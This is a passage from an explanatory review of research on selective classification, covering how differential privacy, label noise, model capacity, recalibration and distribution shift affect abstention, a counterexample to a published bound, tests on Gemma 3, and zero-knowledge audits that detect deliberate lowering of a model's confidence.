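| Dataset | Softmax response, no privacy | Softmax response, ε = 1 | SPTD, no privacy | SPTD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.205 | 0.009 | 0.152 |
| SVHN | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.062 |

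All six methods scored worse at ε = 1 than without privacy on all four datasets. The decline was not always steady, although the paper describes it that way. SelectiveNet scored slightly better at ε = 3 than at ε = 7 on every dataset. Without privacy, SPTD had the worst score of any method on GTSRB, but its score improved to 0.005 at ε = 7 before getting worse again.

At ε = 1, SPTD had the best score on all four datasets. Its advantage over ensembles may be partly because ensembles split the privacy budget among their models, which lowers their accuracy and so worsens their score. The comparison with softmax response is less affected by differences in accuracy, because the two methods use the same training procedure and should be about equally accurate.

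The researchers also asked how many inputs a private model could answer while matching the full-coverage accuracy of a non-private one. These are the shares for SPTD, with softmax response at the strictest level for comparison:

| Dataset | SPTD, ε = 7 | SPTD, ε = 3 | SPTD, ε = 1 | Softmax response, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
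| SVHN | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| GTSRB | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

SPTD kept the most coverage, or tied for the most, in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and privacy level. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, where softmax response kept 0.29. On FashionMNIST, abstention is a workable way to recover lost accuracy even at ε = 1, since the model still answers almost three-quarters of inputs. It is not workable on CIFAR-10, where the coverage of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs, so some runs may have kept almost no coverage.

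### Whether privacy does more than lower accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms abstention beyond the loss of accuracy, but their score alone cannot establish this. On FashionMNIST, the score of softmax response roughly doubled between no privacy and ε = 1, but a random selector's score would also roughly double if accuracy fell from 94% to 86%. The paper's tables don't give the full-coverage accuracies needed to separate the two effects.

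The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain away. A random selector's score can't exceed 0.368 at any accuracy, so SPTD's score of 0.152 at ε = 1 was at least 41% of the random score. Without privacy, SPTD's score was about 13% of the random score, if the network was roughly 93% accurate, as a ResNet-18 was in the later checkpoint experiments. By this measure, SPTD's ordering did get much closer to random at ε = 1.

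That still doesn't show that privacy has an effect of its own, because less accurate models may be worse at detecting their errors. Cattelan and Silva found this pattern in their ImageNet classifiers, even after dividing by the random score and tuning each model's confidence measure. A comparison with a non-private model of equal accuracy is missing. The outlier and rare-class experiments give better reason to suspect a separate effect, at least for unusual examples.

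The size of the harm also depends on the model. *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2023) tested a private network with image symmetries built into its design. On CIFAR-10, the network's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was about 27% lower than a more conventional private network's. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the gain comes from fewer errors.

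Starting from a pre-trained network may help more. Zhang and colleagues trained private classifiers on features from such networks and reached 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 83.0% without privacy. A model like that has much less accuracy to recover by abstaining. The coverage losses reported in 2023 therefore apply to one kind of network and training procedure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are empirical and need a theory to explain them, and that they examined fairness only through class imbalance.

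## Why abstention falls short in practice and how it can be audited

The privacy experiments measured how far selective classifiers fall below the perfect-ordering bound, but did not separate the possible causes. The shortfall might come from ambiguous images, a weak network or badly ordered scores, and each would need a different remedy. Rabanser and Papernot try to divide this shortfall, the selective-classification gap, into parts in an October 2025 paper that appeared at NeurIPS.

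### Five sources of the gap

| Source | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input doesn't settle the label, so even the best classifier is sometimes wrong | Several labels per example; training losses that tolerate wrong labels |
| Limited capacity | The network is too simple to learn the best rule | A larger network; pre-training; learning from a stronger model |
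| Ranking error | Wrong predictions get higher scores than correct ones | Deep ensembles; a separate network that predicts errors |
| Finite samples | There are too few examples to measure accuracy or set the threshold precisely | More held-out data |
| Remainder | Training stops short of the best fit, or the data in use differ from the training data | Better training schedules; adapting the model to the new data |

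The paper's Theorem 1 turns the first four rows into a formula for two-class problems. Let η(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class 1, and η_h(x) the probability that the classifier's prediction on x is right. At coverage c, let A be the set of accepted inputs and A* the equally large set with the highest values of η_h. The theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

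- noise: the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over A
- capacity: the average of |η_h − η| over A
- ranking: the average of η_h over A*, minus its average over A.

For a gap measured on n test examples, the theorem adds C√(log(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant and δ is the chance that the statement fails. This term depends only on the size of the whole test set. But at 10% coverage, selective accuracy is measured on a tenth of the examples, so a worst-case margin of error is about three times as wide as at full coverage. Choosing the threshold also adds error. If it is chosen on 1,000 held-out examples to give 80% coverage, the actual coverage will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.

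### A counterexample to Theorem 1

The inequality is false as printed. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 for every input. Class 1 is impossible for half the inputs and has a probability of 0.5 for the other half. Full-coverage accuracy is therefore 25%, and the perfect-ordering bound at 25% coverage is 100%. If the score ranks the impossible half first, every prediction accepted at that coverage is wrong, so the gap is 1.

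The three terms add up to only 0.5. The noise term is 0 because the accepted inputs have certain labels. The capacity term is 0 because η_h equals η wherever the prediction is class 1. The ranking term is 0.5, since the best ordering would accept inputs from the other half and get half of them right.

The longer proof in the appendix does not resolve this, because it assumes that a classifier with 25% accuracy must be certain to be right on at least 25% of inputs, and here the classifier is certain to be right on none. The capacity term is also flawed. If the classifier predicts class 0 for an input that certainly belongs to class 0, then η_h is 1 and η is 0, so the term counts a perfect prediction as the largest possible error.

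A simpler identity always holds:

gap = (bound − accuracy of the best possible ordering) + ranking error.

In the example, both parts are 0.5. The first part is the loss that remains even under the best ordering when labels are partly random, because nobody can know in advance which predictions will be right. If every input fully determines its label, this part is zero and the whole gap is ranking error. A weak network then widens the gap only by ordering its predictions badly, because its lower accuracy also lowers the bound. The five sources are still a reasonable checklist, but the printed terms do not form the "error budget" the paper describes.

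### Noise and capacity in experiments

Rabanser and Papernot varied noise and model capacity on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. Increasing the noise made the crescents overlap more and lowered the accuracy–coverage curve, and a small neural network came closer to its bound than a linear classifier did. They also tested classifiers on CIFAR images that people had relabelled. Using the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels, they again found that noise contributed significantly to the gap.

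They varied capacity on CIFAR-100 by comparing a small convolutional network with ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50. With softmax response, the area between the curve and the bound was 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50. Almost all the improvement came between the small network and ResNet-18. This area is the accuracy-dependent score from the privacy experiments, so part of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy.

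### Why recalibration rarely helps

An engineer can correct a model's overconfidence after training by passing each confidence score through a function fitted on held-out data. If the function is strictly increasing, the inputs keep their order, so the model accepts the same ones at any given coverage, as in the earlier example of halving every score.

A function with flat stretches can even make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so the choice among the tied inputs is random. Rabanser's thesis lists one form of binning and vector scaling among the ways to improve the ranking. The October paper advises against both, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently worsened it.

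Temperature scaling, the most common correction, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs, called logits, by a number T, as in the remedy for overconfident private models. That cannot reorder the confidence scores when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.493 |
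| (2, 0.9, −5) | 0.750 | 0.559 |

The first input ranks higher at T = 1, but the second ranks higher at T = 3. The first input has two moderately strong classes competing with its top class, while the second has one strong competing class and one negligible one. Raising the temperature strengthens weak competing classes most, and the first input has two that are strong enough to affect its ranking.

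Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare, because the confidence curves of two inputs meet only at isolated temperatures. But two inputs swap if their curves cross anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature, so isolated crossings don't show that swaps are rare. The CIFAR-100 measurements are better evidence. The table uses the figures in Rabanser's thesis, which covers the same experiment. "Gap" is the area below the bound, and "error" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

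| Method | Small network: gap | Error | ResNet-18: gap | Error | WideResNet-50: gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

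The difference is clearest in the small network, where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but left the gap practically unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most in all three cases, by 16% to 24%, though part of that gain may come from their higher accuracy rather than better ordering. The comparison does not include SPTD.

The researchers also propose a test of whether a model's ordering has room to improve. They train a small second network on the classifier's internal features to predict which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features hold information that the confidence score lacks. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over softmax response grew considerably during training, with or without temperature scaling, but it changed little for ensembles and self-adaptive training.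 On Stanford Cars, its advantage was small only for ensembles.

The test is useful, but it is less exact than the paper's conclusion suggests in saying that it "precisely quantifies" the remaining ranking error. The plots show how the advantage changed after the first pass through the training data, so a flat line could hide an advantage that was there from the start. The measure is also based on squared error, so a second network can score better just by being better calibrated, even if it ranks the inputs in the same order.

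### When the data change

All these comparisons use test images that resemble the training images. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most research on abstention assumes the same of deployment data. But a hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere may have different scanners, staining methods and patients.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this with CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. The curve fell further below its bound as the damage got worse. They found the same problem on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose training and test images come from different hospitals. The model was confidently wrong more often, so abstaining became less effective at removing errors as errors became more common.

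Lower accuracy alone would widen the measured gap somewhat, so the results don't show how much of the change comes from worse ordering. They may also understate the practical problem, because an accuracy–coverage curve shows accuracy at each level of coverage, as if someone had chosen a new threshold for the changed data. A deployed system normally keeps its old threshold. If the new images lower its confidence, it may abstain far more often than planned, and if they don't, it may accept many more errors. The researchers recommend using statistical tests to compare incoming data with the training data, and adapting the model when they differ.

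### A first test on language models

The paper's appendix applies the same analysis to Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. The researchers tested the 4-billion and 12-billion parameter versions on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). They used the softmax probability of the answer's first token as the confidence score.

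The larger model had a smaller gap on both tests, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that capacity reduces the gap. But the larger model was also more accurate, so the last column below uses Cattelan and Silva's correction, which divides each gap by a random selector's score at the same accuracy.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy | Gap | Share of random selector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
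| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

The larger model is more accurate, but on this measure it is no better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

The researchers also split the MMLU questions into quarters by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. The latter is close to a random selector's maximum of 0.368, so the model's confidence was little help in deciding when to abstain on those questions. But disagreement may reflect hard questions as well as bad labels, so this test doesn't isolate label noise.

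The earlier calibration findings also held. Temperature scaling improved the smaller model's calibration but not its gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions. Free-form writing has no fixed set of classes, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine the probabilities of many tokens into one confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot call the work preliminary and leave open-ended answers to later research.

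### Auditing a model's uncertainty

An institution can also abuse abstention by deliberately lowering a model's confidence for people it does not want to serve and presenting the refusals as caution. An audit of accuracy would not reveal this. In the main tests in *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), such tampering changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on each of five datasets.

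A model that is right about a group of people 95% of the time but reports 60% confidence is miscalibrated, and an auditor can measure the mismatch. The audit therefore compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset, a set of labelled examples that ideally comes from the auditor.

The institution may not want to hand over its model, and the auditor has no reason to trust confidence values that the institution merely reports. The audit solves both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

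1. The institution commits to a model, which fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them.
2. For every reference example, it proves that the confidence and the predicted label came from that model.
3. Still in encrypted form, the protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and totals the confidence and the correct answers in each bin.
4. The institution proves whether the difference between average confidence and accuracy is within a public tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

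These steps cover the reference data. To show that a particular customer's refusal came from the audited model, the institution would also have to prove the prediction for that customer against the same commitment.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the audit on artificial data, two image datasets and two tables of personal records. The image datasets were CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, and UTKFace, where the model predicts a person's age group from a photograph. The tables were Credit, which concerns loan repayment, and Adult, which concerns income. The times below are the reported time per example multiplied by the size of the reference dataset.

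| Dataset | Share of data targeted | Calibration error before tampering | After tampering | Error in the affected bin | Time for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 14 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | Up to 39 days |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 18 days |
| Credit | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 1 hour |
| Adult | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 2 hours |

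Tampering at least doubled the overall calibration error on every dataset, and the error in the affected bin was much larger. On CIFAR-100 the overall error rose by 0.116, but changing the confidence of 1% of the images can alter it by at most 0.02, so most of the rise must come from other images. An institution whose tampering affected other images less would be harder to detect from the overall error.

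Whether a model passes also depends on the tolerance. The researchers give 0.01 to 0.03 as an example for the overall error, but three of the five untampered models exceed 0.03, even after calibration with temperature scaling. These models would also fail a bin-by-bin check at 0.03, because at least one bin must be as far off as the average. On Credit and Adult, the tampered models stay below 0.03 overall, so only the bin-by-bin check would catch them. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate. It treats a failed audit as a reason to investigate, since calibration can be poor for reasons other than tampering.

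The times are for one laptop running both sides of the protocol, and the image dataset times are estimates. Auditing the small models for tabular data is practical. For UTKFace, the two sides would also need to exchange about 6 terabytes of data, so the researchers suggest spreading the computation over several machines or using fewer reference examples.

Using fewer examples has its own risk, because the audit works only if the reference data include enough of the people affected. Suppose a bin contains 100 people for whom the model reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Adding 100 people for whom it also reports 60% confidence but is right 95% of the time raises the bin's accuracy to 77.5%, an obvious mismatch. Adding only ten such people raises it to 63.2%, which could pass as ordinary miscalibration. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted examples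 from their reference data, detection got worse on every dataset.

It therefore matters who chooses the data. If the auditor collects fresh examples, the institution can't make the test easier, but the auditor has to know which groups might be at risk. The protocol also lets the institution supply the data privately, which costs less but requires the auditor to trust that the data are representative.

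### Unequal abstention without tampering

A model can also pass a calibration audit and still abstain much more often for one group than for another. Suppose a lender's model is 95% confident about 90 of 100 applicants in one group and 60% confident about the other 10. In a second group of 100, it is 95% confident about 50 and 60% confident about the other 50. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, it abstains on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Selective accuracy is 95% for both groups, so neither selective accuracy nor calibration reveals the difference.

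Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups, a warning Rabanser and Papernot credit to the 2021 paper *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues. The privacy experiments with rare classes show one way this can happen. When the model accepts wrong predictions for a rare class before correct ones, abstaining more often makes its accepted answers for that class less accurate.

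Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap separately for each sensitive group and checking whether the confidence score relies on misleading correlations. They also ask operators to document what happens to people when the model abstains on their cases. In the lending example, a prompt review by a competent loan officer might do the second group little harm, but a slow and demanding review would burden its members five times as often as members of the first group.
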